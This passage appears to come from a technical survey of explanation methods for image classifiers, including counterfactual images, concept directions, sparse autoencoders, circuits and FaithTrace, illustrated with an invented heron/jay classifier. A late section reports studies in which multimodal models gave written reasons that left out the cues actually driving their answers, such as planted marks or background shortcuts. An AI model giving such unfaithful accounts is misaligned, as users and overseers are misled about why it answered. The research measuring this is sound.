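In a photograph, the smallest change that flips the label is usually invisible. Suppose a full-sized network also gives the marsh jay m = 3. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible levels. If moving one number by one level lowers m by 0.00003, moving every number one level in the right direction lowers it by 4.5. The output becomes "jay" with a confidence of 0.82, and the photograph looks the same.

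This is an adversarial example, an image with a change too small for people to notice that still changes the network's label. It is also an excellent counterfactual when measured by squared distance. Changing half the pixels by 50 levels, which might remove the marsh, would put the image 1,250 times as far from the original by that measure. But the user learns nothing about marshes or necks from a change they can't see.

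Wachter and colleagues described one kind of adversarial change as "a counterfactual by a different name". They suggested that adversarial images lie just outside the space of real images, so a counterfactual's realism matters at least as much as its closeness to the original. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) also treats the searches for counterfactuals and adversarial examples as formally the same, and Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for the two are equivalent.

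Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ in how they relate to the true label and in how far they may be from the original image. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly. By that standard, invisible noise that corrects the label on the marsh jay would not count as adversarial, but it would be just as uninformative as noise that does.

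Researchers therefore usually add a third requirement. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the task as

minimise d(x, x') subject to f(x') < 0 and x' ∈ M

where f is positive for the original label and M is the set of realistic images. Nobody has an exact description of M, so each method needs some substitute for it.

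### Hiding and swapping regions

Changing only whole regions of an image is one way to avoid invisible noise. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (Vermeire and Martens, 2020) presents SEDC, a program that divides a photograph into segments of similar pixels and replaces segments with an average colour or a blur until the label changes. It tries each segment alone, and if none changes the label, it adds others to the one that lowered the confidence most. In a photograph of a chihuahua, hiding two of the 37 segments, both near the nose, changed the label to "French bulldog". A variant called SEDC-T searches for replacements that produce a label the user chooses.

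This step-by-step search can return more cues than necessary, as it does for the heron in a marsh. Of the three cues, only the plumage lowers the confidence when hidden alone, so SEDC starts with it. It then adds the marsh and the neck and returns all three. An optional last step tests every smaller combination and would drop the plumage. When Vermeire and Martens ran that step on 100 photographs of cats, it found a smaller answer for only two. For two others, with 16 and 23 hidden segments, it took more than 15 seconds.

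SEDC can remove evidence but can't add any, and its patches look unnatural. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier alternative by Goyal and colleagues, which replaces regions of an image with pieces of a photograph from the desired category. Given a photograph of a jay in a wood, this method could replace the marsh behind the marsh jay with trees. For the heron in a marsh, it would have to replace both the background and the bird, leaving little of the original. Chowdhury and colleagues add that these methods need a large and varied set of photographs and often fail to find an answer.

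### Editing with a generator

A generative model can draw things that are not in any stored photograph. Some methods search among the short codes that such a model turns into pictures, as CLUE does. Nikolov (2024), in *How Does Predictive Uncertainty Quantification Correlate with the Plausibility of Counterfactual Explanations*, gives the general objective, in which g is the generator and z the code:

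loss of f(g(z)) for the desired label + λ × cost of g(z)

This rules out most meaningless noise, but a short code often loses details of the original image. When DiVE, an early method of this kind, edited faces to change a smile, a face recognition network matched only 35.7% of the edited faces to the original person.

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures, preserve more of the original. Guided diffusion adds noise to the original photograph and then removes it in steps, shifting the picture slightly at each step to raise the probability of the desired label. The denoising tends to remove faint patterns that real photographs don't have. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) presents ACE, a method that starts from an adversarial attack and filters it through a diffusion model, which turns it into a visible change such as a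 different expression. *DocVCE* (2025) describes further safeguards in other methods, including one that uses gradients from a second classifier trained to resist adversarial changes.

FiRe is a recent method of this family. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, keep the noise at one level throughout instead of gradually reducing it. The procedure is as follows:

1. FiRe mixes the original picture X with random noise N to get Z = 0.6X + 0.4N.
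2. It computes the gradient of the desired label's logit for each pixel, averaged over 20 slightly altered copies. It selects the pixels with the largest gradients (5% of them for smiles in small photographs), keeps the largest connected patch, and widens it a little.
3. It computes a loss with three parts. The first is high when the desired label is improbable, and the other two, with weights of 0.20 and 0.01, penalise visible differences from the original and local artefacts.
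4. It changes Z in the direction that lowers this loss, but only inside the current patch and earlier ones.
5. A generator turns Z into a clean picture in one step. FiRe pastes the current patch of that picture into the original, with soft edges.
6. It stops once the desired label has a probability of 0.85, or after 15 rounds.

The size of each change depends on how far the picture still has to go. After the first round it is

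0.02 × (k/14) × max(0, 0.85 - p)/0.85

where k counts the rounds from 0 and p is the current probability of the desired label. The changes grow if the label resists and shrink as p approaches 0.85.

Zeng and colleagues compared FiRe with earlier methods on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photos. The table shows the results for adding or removing a smile. Face similarity has a maximum of 1, which means that a face-recognition network represents the original and edited faces identically. Realism is measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of the edited pictures with those of real ones. A lower FID is better.

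| Method | Label changed | Face similarity | FID | Other attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 0.73 | 3.17 | 3.72 |
| ACE | 97.6% | 0.87 | 1.27 | 2.94 |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 0.91 | 0.71 | 2.78 |
| FiRe | 100% | 0.93 | 0.69 | 1.71 |

DiME was the first method to use diffusion models for this purpose, and MaskDiME is FiRe's immediate predecessor. The last column gives the average number of facial attributes that changed unintentionally. FiRe also changed the label on every chest X-ray in a test that involved removing a pacemaker, which a classifier can use as a shortcut. Stopping early helps, since the FID worsened from 1.98 to 3.47 when Zeng and colleagues let the edits to larger photographs of smiles continue.

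These tests use questions with two possible answers, and most have a small, obvious region to edit. FiRe's final picture differs from the original in only one connected patch. That works for editing a smile, but it could easily fail for the heron in a marsh if the patch covered the neck and left most of the marsh visible.

In *MaskDiME*, Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of photographs. Their method changed the label in 99.7% to 100% of cases for three pairs of similar ImageNet categories, such as sorrel horses and zebras. On street scenes, where the classifier chose between driving on and slowing down, it changed the label every time, sometimes by changing the colour of a traffic light. They warn that the gradients behind their edits can be noisy when there are many categories. They add that the FID can make a method look better than it is if the method leaves most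 of the picture untouched, and that nobody has true counterfactuals to compare the results with.

### Realistic edits can still be adversarial

High scores for success, closeness and realism do not prove that an edit reveals anything general about the classifier. Bender and colleagues argue that a network's output can fluctuate erratically even among realistic images, so using a generator isn't enough. To test for this, they train a copy of the classifier, from different starting weights, to imitate the original, and count how many successful edits also change the copy's label.

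For classifiers of blond hair, 64.1% of DiME's successful edits also worked on the copy, as did 80.4% of ACE's. When the researchers added a copyright tag to photographs so that it correlated with smiling in the training data, only 12.4% of DiME's edits carried over. Their own method, SCE, follows the gradients of a smoother imitation of the classifier, and its rates in these two tests were 97.8% and 100%. SCE also needs the generator. Without one, its rate fell from 96.1% to 41.4% in a test with simple pictures of squares.

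An edit that fails this test still shows one way to change the original network's label for that picture, but it is a poor guide to how the network labels similar pictures. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same test and also requires that realistic images very close to the counterfactual receive the new label.

### The Mirror method

Chowdhury and colleagues object that many methods rely on generators and encoders that have little to do with the classifier. Their method, Mirror-CFE, starts from the classifier's last feature layer, where the boundary between two labels is a flat surface. It treats this boundary as a mirror. If z is the picture's list of features, w the difference between the two labels' weights, and b the difference between their constants, the path to the mirror image is

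z(k) = z - 2k (w · z + b) w / |w|²

At k = 0 the features are those of the original picture, at k = 0.5 they lie on the boundary, and at k = 1 they are the original's reflection across the boundary, which swaps the probabilities of the two labels. The log-odds along the path are (1 - 2k)m, so a picture with m = 3 ends at -3. The printed formula divides by the length of w only once, which is correct only if that length is 1.

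Suppose the features of the heron-and-jay classifier are max(W, L) and B, with weights of 6 and 1. The marsh jay has the features (1, 1), and its reflection is about (0.03, 0.84). The first feature drops almost to zero and the plumage fades slightly. But the heron in a marsh has the same features and therefore the same reflection. The features don't show whether a program should erase a marsh, a neck or both, so the program must get that information from the original picture.

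Mirror-CFE uses a generator to draw the image, with extra connections that pass it information from the classifier's earlier layers. Training rewards the generator for realistic images that receive the intended probabilities. Chowdhury and colleagues initially also rewarded closeness to the original image, but the generator learned to add invisible noise. They replaced this reward with a rule that distances between images should be roughly proportional to distances between their features.

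The researchers blurred each edited picture and ran the classifier again to check for adversarial results. On handwritten digits, Mirror-CFE's first successful edit produced the desired label 100% of the time before blurring and 99% after. The best earlier method fell from 100% to 79%. Another method, REVISE, produced pictures that were closer to the originals and had a better FID, a measure of realism, but it succeeded only 2% of the time, so those scores mean very little.

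The blur test isn't conclusive either. For some clothes and for blood cells, Chowdhury and colleagues judged the first edits they showed to be adversarial, even though 99% of edits on those collections survived blurring. Visible changes appeared only further along the path, towards k = 1.

They also used the path to examine what would have corrected a wrong label. The network had read a handwritten 4 as a 9, so they followed the path from "9" to "4". When k was nearly 0.8, the top of the digit bent upwards and the network's confidence in "4" rose sharply. The network also labelled a checked coat "shirt". Many shirts in that collection have checks, and the edit towards "coat" removed the checks. These are only two examples, chosen by the researchers, and both required someone to supply the correct label first.

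### How counterfactual images mislead

Even a visible, realistic edit can mislead, often because several edits are equally close. For the jay in a wood, adding either a wetland or a long neck would produce "heron" with a confidence of 0.95. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) notes that it is often unclear which counterfactuals, or how many, to show. As with sufficient sets, a user who sees only one edit may wrongly dismiss the other cue. Wachter and colleagues warn against this inference. For example, a counterfactual that leaves a person's race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

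The ambiguity shows when repeated searches with different random noise return different pictures. SCE deliberately looks for alternatives by preventing each new edit from repeating the previous one. For blond hair, it found that changing either the hair colour or features associated with men and women could change the label, which exposed a shortcut. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) instead combines all the closest answers into a single "or" statement, which for the jay in a wood would be "a wetland or a long neck".

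An edit can also change several related things at once. A generator trained on photographs of birds might replace the marsh behind the jay with a wood and also make the plumage duller, because the light in a wood is different. A difference image shows every altered pixel, so the user can see both changes and undo them one at a time. Restoring the blue plumage leaves the label as "jay", but restoring the marsh changes it back to "heron".

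Researchers disagree about whether correlated features should change together. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, let users switch named features on and off, and want the edits to respect correlations between them. One common score also rewards edits that follow the correlations in the training data, and FiRe does worse on it than ACE. Following the correlations makes a picture more believable, but someone who suspects the classifier of using a shortcut needs to change correlated features separately, such as the marshes and long necks in the training pictures.

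The hardest problem to notice is that a generator can add features typical of the category that the classifier doesn't use. A generator turning the heron in a marsh into a "jay" might remove the marsh and the neck but also add a jay's barred wings. The invented classifier has no cue for barred wings, so their addition is not evidence of how it works. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* acknowledges that it can be hard to tell whether such an image reflects the classifier, the generator or an accident of the search. Its method avoids generators and restricts edits to evidence the classifier has been found to depend on.

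He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, leave out the classifier altogether. They compare two sets of medical images, such as those of patients and healthy people, separate what the sets share from what distinguishes them, and swap only the distinguishing features. They present the omission of the classifier as an advantage, because its biases can't distort the result. The method is useful for studying a disease, but it would produce the same image whether a classifier relied on the neck or the marsh.

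Nikolov repeats Altmeyer and colleagues' useful distinction between plausible counterfactuals, which could have come from the real images of the new category, and faithful ones, which could have come from the images the classifier has learned to associate with that category. One sign that the generator, rather than the classifier, determines the edits is that they stay the same when the user switches to a classifier with a different rule. Another is that undoing part of an edit doesn't change the classifier's output.

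### Saliency maps and counterfactual images compared

| | Saliency map | Counterfactual image |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How much does each region contribute to the output? | What change would produce another label? |
| Output | Scores laid over the original picture | A new picture with its own label and confidence |
| What it can miss | Whether changing a bright region would change the label | Other equally close changes, and cues that affected only the confidence |
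| Cost | From one backward pass to thousands of runs | Dozens of runs or more to hide segments; hours of training for a new generator, then under a second per picture with FiRe |
| For a confident error | Where the support for the wrong label lies | What would have produced the right label |

Shapley scores and counterfactuals can differ without either being wrong. For the heron in a marsh, the Shapley scores divide the credit between the marsh and the neck, whereas the counterfactual shows that both must be removed to change the label. But the closest counterfactual for the marsh jay doesn't change the plumage, so a user wouldn't learn from it that the plumage raised the confidence.

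Vermeire and Martens compared the two approaches on 100 photographs of cats. For each photograph, they hid as many of SHAP's highest-ranked segments as SEDC had needed to change the label. This changed the label in 61.9% of cases. Doing the same with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on partly hidden pictures, changed it in 48.7%. SEDC's figure was 100% by construction. SEDC averaged 2.8 seconds per picture, compared with 26 for LIME and 35 for SHAP, but it took much longer when the evidence was scattered across the picture.

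Heat maps also struggle to show why a network chose one label over another. For the chihuahua, Vermeire and Martens made heat maps for "chihuahua", "French bulldog" and "tennis ball" by passing each label's score back through the network to the pixels, and the three maps were almost indistinguishable. A counterfactual aimed at "French bulldog" has to show a difference between the two breeds. Bender and colleagues add that counterfactuals can reveal changes in colour or image quality that a map of important regions may not convey. However, the search for a counterfactual can get stuck and return nothing, whereas a map method always produces a map.

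Searching for changes that would produce the correct label is most useful for confident errors because, unlike CLUE, it does not require the classifier to be uncertain. Vermeire and Martens applied SEDC-T to 2,121 misclassified photographs and reached the correct label within 15 seconds in 86% of them. In one, the network had labelled a beacon "missile", and hiding clouds that resembled a missile's exhaust corrected the label.

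A failed search can also be informative. SEDC-T failed on 36 of 57 photographs of a computer mouse that the network had labelled "desk". All 36 showed both a mouse and a desk, so "desk" was arguably a correct label as well.

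## Naming what the network recognised, in concepts and words

In the beacon photograph, a person had to notice that the clouds looked like exhaust. Saliency maps also leave the user to guess what the network recognised, as Kuroki and Yamasaki point out in *CE-FAM* (2025). If a map highlights the blue patch on a jay's wing, the network may have responded to the colour, the fine barring or the outline of the feathers.

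Rerunning the classifier with the patch turned grey and the barring unchanged tests only properties that someone has thought of. Concept methods look for patterns of activity inside the network that match something a person can name.

### Concept directions found from examples

The best-known method is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. To find out whether "wetland" affects a label, the user takes these steps:

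1. Collect pictures of wetlands and a set of other pictures.
2. Run them all through the network and record the activity of one layer, which gives a list of numbers for each picture.
3. Fit a flat boundary between the two groups. The direction v at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the wetland side, represents the concept.
4. For the picture to be explained, calculate how fast the label's logit rises as the activity moves in that direction:

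sensitivity to the concept = gradient of the logit · v

Suppose one layer of the heron-and-jay classifier holds W, L and B as separate numbers, so the wetland direction is (1, 0, 0). The sensitivity of m to "wetland" is 6 for the jay beside the marsh and 0 for the heron on dry sand, because the heron's neck already contributes everything a wetland could add. Like the plain gradient, the sensitivity is also 6 for the jay in a wood, even though that image contains no wetland.

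The direction also depends on the example pictures. If every wetland picture also shows a heron and every other picture shows a jay in a wood, the boundary can't distinguish wetlands from herons' necks. The direction becomes (0.71, 0.71, 0), and the heron on dry sand gets a "wetland" sensitivity of 4.2. Using pictures of marshes and woods without birds would avoid this.

TCAV usually summarises a category by the share of its pictures that have a positive sensitivity to a concept. In the invented classifier, the sensitivity to blue plumage is 1 for every picture, so plumage would score 100%, although it never determines a label. For a single picture, the size of the sensitivity is more useful than the share.

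TCAV does not show where in the picture the concept is. An older method, Network Dissection, locates the concept by linking it to a single channel (one of the feature maps in a layer) if the channel's active area overlaps enough with regions people have marked. Kuroki and Yamasaki found that several channels can match one concept and that the best match varies from picture to picture.

CE-FAM combines channels and takes its concept names from CLIP, a vision-language model trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. CE-FAM trains a small network to predict CLIP's list for a picture from the classifier's activity. It can then score any phrase by how similar CLIP's list for the phrase is to the predicted list, and apply Grad-CAM to the score to locate the concept in the picture. To measure how much a concept contributed to the label, it masks the channels that matter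 most to the concept and records how far the label's probability falls.

Kuroki and Yamasaki tested the regions on photographs in which people had outlined objects, parts, colours and materials. With ResNet-50, an average of 15.4% of a map's brightness fell inside the right outline, compared with 14.6% and 11.7% for two methods that match concepts to single channels. For parts of objects, the figure was 6.7%. A low figure is likely when the parts are small, but such a region is still only a rough guide to where the part is.

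Methods like CE-FAM make it much easier to name concepts because nobody has to collect labelled examples. The drawback is that the names now depend on what a second model associates with a picture.

### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike the methods above, which start from a concept that someone has chosen, a sparse autoencoder learns features from the network's activity without being given any names. Single units are often hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things, such as reeds and barred feathers. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have units by storing them as overlapping directions.

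A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate these directions. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how to train one on a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and mixes information between them. If e is the activity at one patch, the autoencoder computes

features: z = σ(E(e - b) + c)

reconstruction: ê = Dz + b

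Here E and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned or fixed offsets, and σ sets weak responses to zero. The list z is usually much longer than e. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training favours a close reconstruction with few active features. A person then has to name each feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested how well such names predict a feature's activity. A captioning model described each square of a 4-by-4 grid over the pictures. A language model was given the captions and the feature's activity for five pictures that strongly activated it, and proposed a name. It then used the name to predict the feature's activity in ten further pictures, half of them random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, so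 a perfect name would score 1.

For two features, the language model and most of the people in a small survey gave much the same names, "water" and "branches". The model scored 0.88 for "water" and 0.66 for "branches", while people averaged 0.63 and 0.51. These features were unusually easy to name. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and dataset, the average naming score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though the reconstructions captured 89% to 99% of the variation in the network's activity. An autoencoder can reconstruct a network's activity closely and still produce features that are hard to name.

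Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the low scores may be due to the captions or the language model. They also found that the usual measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with one another, so a good score on one of them is weak evidence that a feature means what its name suggests.

The place where a feature is active can also mislead. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) shows that the patches where a feature is active are often not the patches that caused it to activate. One feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth also needed eyes and a nose. Similarly, a "water" feature active on the marsh might depend on the bird standing in it.

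Even a well-named feature may have no effect on the label. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a coherent set of top-activating pictures does not establish that a feature influences the output. The test is to switch the feature off, pass the altered activity through the rest of the network and see whether the label changes. For the heron in a marsh, switching off "water" would leave the label unchanged, because the neck is enough to produce it.

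*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders find valid and interpretable features in several kinds of vision model, but Chiaburu and colleagues cite a growing number of papers that find such features unstable. When explaining a single label, a sparse feature is best treated as a hypothesis to test.

### Circuits

A circuit is a group of units, and the weights between them, that carries out one step of a network's calculation. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 that detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. To trace a circuit, researchers start from a unit or feature that matters to the output, follow its largest weights back to earlier units, and change those units to check that the later ones respond as expected.

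The heron-and-jay classifier can illustrate why this is worth doing. A network can't take a maximum directly, but it can compute one with a unit h that outputs W - L when that is positive and 0 otherwise:

h = max(0, W - L)

m = -4 + 6L + 6h + B

This gives the same m as before for every combination of cues. For the jay beside the marsh, h is 1, and setting it to 0 lowers m from 3 to -3 and changes the label to "jay". For both herons, h is already 0, so the change has no effect. Deleting h would remove the shortcut and leave the response to long necks intact.

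Another network might compute the maximum as W + max(0, L - W). Its outputs would be identical, but for the image of a heron in a marsh, the whole score would pass through the marsh.

Real networks are far harder to trace. A more modest experiment is to copy internal activity from one run into another. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, did this with three models that answer questions about pictures. They marked a wrong answer on each picture, then copied the model's activity from just before it answered into a run with no picture. Compared with activity copied from unmarked pictures, this raised the probability of the marked answer by 38.5, 8.3 and 48.5 percentage points in the three models.

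The activity therefore carried the wrong answer, but the experiment does not show whether it also carried information about the mark, or which units turned that information into the wrong answer. So Rahimiakbar and colleagues do not treat the result as evidence of the mechanism. Doubts about sparse features also apply to circuits built from them. At present, finding a full circuit for one label in a large network is more a goal than a routine practice.

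### FaithTrace

*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) presents FaithTrace, which explains a label with a short phrase. It resembles TCAV but gets the concept's direction from the phrase instead of from example pictures. It leaves the classifier unchanged and needs no written explanations to learn from.

Let z be the classifier's last list of features for a picture. FaithTrace works as follows:

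1. It learns a conversion h(z) = Az + b from the classifier's features to CLIP's list for the same picture. Training uses a fifth of the ImageNet training pictures and minimises the squared distance between the two lists.
2. For a phrase t, it calculates the similarity s, which is the cosine of the angle between h(z) and CLIP's list for the phrase.
3. It finds the direction in which a small change to z would raise s fastest. If u is h(z) scaled to length 1 and q is the phrase's list scaled to length 1, this direction is

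v = Aᵀ(q - s u) / |h(z)|

4. It scales v to length 1 and calculates the directional derivative of the label's logit g:

score of the phrase = gradient of g at z · v / |v|

5. It ranks all the candidate phrases by this score and returns the highest.

FaithTrace shifts the features slightly to increase CLIP's match between the picture and "wetland habitat", and measures how fast the heron logit rises. Earlier methods chose phrases only by their resemblance to the picture. Text-To-Concept picks the phrases closest to h(z), and TEXTER picks those closest to an artificial picture that exaggerates the features that mattered most. For a bird called a bee-eater, one of these earlier methods returned "distinctive chirping sound", which no photograph can show, while FaithTrace returned "iridescent green plumage".

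The table below gives results for ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using each method's top phrase. The last two columns come from larger shifts in the features, in six steps from 1% to 32% of the length of z. They show the total amount by which the network's advantage for the label, expressed as a confidence between 0 and 1, rose when the features moved towards the phrase and fell when they moved away.

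| Method | Average score | Phrases with a negative score | Rise towards phrase | Fall away from phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrase | -0.041 | 85.5% | -0.0002 | 0.0073 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.014 | 39.0% | -0.0001 | 0.0095 |
| TEXTER | 0.031 | 25.4% | 0.0122 | 0.0258 |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 3.6% | 0.0373 | 0.0550 |

The first two columns can't show that FaithTrace is better, because they report the same score it uses to choose phrases. No method that picks from the same list could beat its top phrase on that score. The tests in the other two columns are a little more independent, since they use larger shifts and compare the label with its closest competitor, but they still move the features in the same directions. Editing the photograph would be a stronger test.

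FaithTrace is also limited by its list of phrases. For each picture, it chooses from 130 phrases. A language model writes 100 of them from the predicted label alone, and a vision-language model writes the other 30 from the label and the picture. If the classifier relied on something nobody would associate with the label, such as a watermark, the list might not contain it, but FaithTrace would still return its highest-ranked phrase.

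Yamauchi and colleagues also applied FaithTrace to a photograph of a jay that a classifier had labelled "little blue heron". Text-To-Concept explained the label with "bird in motion" and TEXTER with "foraging behavior", both with scores just below zero. FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat", with a score of 0.059. Most of the little blue herons in the training pictures stood in wetlands, so Yamauchi and colleagues concluded that the classifier had relied on a false association with the background.

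This case from a real network is almost exactly like the invented marsh jay example, and the conclusion is plausible. Moving the features towards "wetland habitat" raised the confidence by a total of 0.37 over the six steps, compared with 0.03 for "bird in motion". Moving away from "wetland habitat" lowered it by 1.03, but moving away from "bird in motion" also lowered it by 0.77, so much of the fall seems to come from disturbing the features rather than from the habitat concept itself.

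FaithTrace can also fail to distinguish cues that the last layer has merged. If the heron-and-jay classifier's last layer held only max(W, L) and B, a wetland and a long neck would have the same effect on it. "Wetland habitat" and "long neck" would then probably get nearly the same score for the marsh jay, although the bird has no long neck. Like most saliency maps, FaithTrace explains the score for one label without comparing it with another.

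### Models built to give reasons

Engineers can build a classifier around named concepts instead of explaining a finished one. A concept bottleneck model first scores concepts such as "wetland", "long neck" and "blue plumage", then computes the label from those scores alone, usually with one weight for each. The scores and weights are the explanation. Building such a model traditionally required people to mark the concepts in every training picture. Newer versions get the concept scores from a vision-language model, but someone still has to train a new model.

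The explanation seems faithful by design, because the label has no other route. But a concept score can carry information that its name does not suggest. Suppose a bottleneck model has only the concept "long neck", with a score x between 0 and 1, and computes m = 20x - 4. During training, the network can lower its loss by raising x slightly whenever it detects a marsh:

| Picture | Neck score x | Neck reported? | m | Output |
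|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay in a wood | 0.02 | no | -3.6 | jay, 0.97 |
| Jay beside a marsh | 0.40 | no | 4.0 | heron, 0.98 |

The model scores the long neck as absent in both pictures, but it labels them differently. The marsh affected the label through small differences in the neck score. Researchers call this concept leakage and have found it in trained bottleneck models. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would prevent this and make both labels "jay", but it usually reduces accuracy. A user can quickly check a single picture by rounding its scores, and should distrust the stated reasons if the label changes.

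Prototype networks explain a classification by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples. During training, the network stores a few characteristic patches from the training pictures of each category. It then compares every patch of a new picture with them and adds up the weighted similarities. Suppose the heron score is 5 times the similarity to a patch of reeds plus 5 times the similarity to a heron's neck, and the jay score is 5 times the similarity to a barred wing. If the marsh jay has similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6, the scores are 5 for "heron" and 3 for "jay", and the confidence in "heron" is 0.88. The network would display the picture's reeds next to the stored reeds, so a user could see that it had relied on the shortcut.

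The comparison doesn't show what the two patches have in common, though. If the network matches a blue patch with a stored blue patch, the user still has to decide whether the match is based on colour, texture or shape. The match can also depend on information outside the displayed patches, because in a deep network the numbers for one patch depend partly on its surroundings. Han and colleagues found the same problem with sparse features. A patch showing only a bird's back might match a heron's back partly because both are surrounded by water.

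### Multimodal models that state a reason

A multimodal model takes a picture and a question and answers in words, so it can label a bird and give a reason in the same reply. This kind of explanation is the easiest to obtain and to believe. But if a user asks the model why a different classifier output "heron", it can only guess. Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) address this in *CAuSE* by training a separate text generator to match a fixed classifier's behaviour, including when they swap parts of the classifier's internal activity between inputs.

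In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) tested whether models mention the background when it affects their labels. They gave 12 multimodal models photographs from Waterbirds and had them reason in writing before choosing "waterbird" or "landbird". All 12 did worse when the background did not match the bird. Accuracy fell from 96% to 64% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 97% to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another language model judged that the written reasoning gave the background as a reason in 41% to 94% of cases, depending on the multimodal model.

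The models were asked whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair, which is more common among the women in that collection. Most of the models were less accurate on blond men and on women with other hair colours, but their explanations gave gender as a reason in at most 1% of cases. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models' explanations include the cues that sound like reasonable grounds for an answer and omit the others. If so, the explanations are most likely to omit a shortcut when it would be embarrassing.

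This experiment compared different sets of photographs, so it can't show that the background or the person's gender determined any one label. The photographs of blond men may have been harder to classify for other reasons, such as lighting or short hair. A firmer test would compare the labels for the same picture with and without the cue.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues ran such a test in November 2026. They used scenes of coloured polygons and asked questions such as what colour the eight-sided one was. They then added marks to the picture that indicated a wrong answer was correct, without changing the polygons. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly for 50 of the unmarked scenes. With the marks, it gave that wrong answer for 44 of the 50, and in 40 of those cases its explanation did not mention the marks. The explanations typically described the wrong colour as something the model had seen.

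When they added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the errors rose to 49. Only six of the 49 explanations mentioned neither cue, but 35 mentioned only the written hint and eight mentioned the marks. An explanation can therefore look more honest because it names one real influence, yet still leave out another.

The results varied widely between models. Qwen3.5-9B followed the marks in 8 of 48 scenes and mentioned them in 6 of those. Small tests of newer commercial models included both cues. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned a cue every time. GPT-6 Luna followed them in 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity without mentioning either, but did not follow them in any of the 48 questions about recoloured photographs.

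Asking for better explanations gave mixed results. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to list its evidence and mention any cues, its unacknowledged errors on 40 polygon scenes fell from six to zero, though it still got 39 scenes wrong. On 65 recoloured photographs, the same request raised its unacknowledged errors from about 46 to 60.

They also tested whether the written reasoning affected the answer. For 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues, they inserted the reasoning that the model had produced without the cues. The model then answered 30 correctly. It answered 38 correctly when they inserted only its earlier answer, and one when they inserted the reasoning with the answer removed. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by containing the answer, although the text left after removing the answer was often too generic to be of much use.

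A different approach tests the visual features that a model cites in its explanation. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) ask a model a question about a picture, extract up to two visual features from its explanation, and use an image generator to alter them one after the other. Software checks that each change is mostly confined to the right region. The model then answers the question again, and a language model judges whether the new answer and explanation fit the altered picture. In one example, a model identified a racket by its strings. After the generator replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still mentioned strings.

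Across 300 pictures, six models each passed between 44% and 60% of these tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best. Two people independently judged 100 of the altered pictures. When they agreed with each other, the automatic verdict matched theirs 94% of the time.

An unchanged answer can pass the test, because other evidence in the picture may still support it. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) used an earlier version of the test, in which altering any decisive feature should change the output. The newer rule is better for a picture like the heron in a marsh, where removing either the neck or the marsh should not change the label.

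However, the test can miss the real reason for a label because it only alters features that the explanation mentions. Suppose a multimodal model labelled the marsh jay "heron" because of the marsh but gave the bird's blue plumage as the reason. The generator would turn the plumage brown and leave the marsh unchanged, and the model might then answer "heron, because of its posture". This worry is realistic, since *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that models often still confidently confirmed that an object was in a picture after researchers had removed it, apparently because the surrounding scene was enough.

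Rahimiakbar and colleagues' test has the opposite limitation. It detects an omitted cue, but only if the researchers planted it. Both tests also compare outputs with other outputs. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) cites an argument that such tests establish that a model is consistent with itself, not that it is faithful to its internal calculation.

### What each method would give for the marsh jay

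The methods in the first four rows of the table explain an existing classifier. The last three rows describe models that would replace it, so their explanations would apply only to their own labels.

| Method | Likely explanation of "heron" | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Concept directions | Sensitivity of 6 to "wetland", 1 to "blue plumage" and 0 to "long neck" | Whether the picture contains a wetland, and whether the example pictures mixed wetlands with herons |
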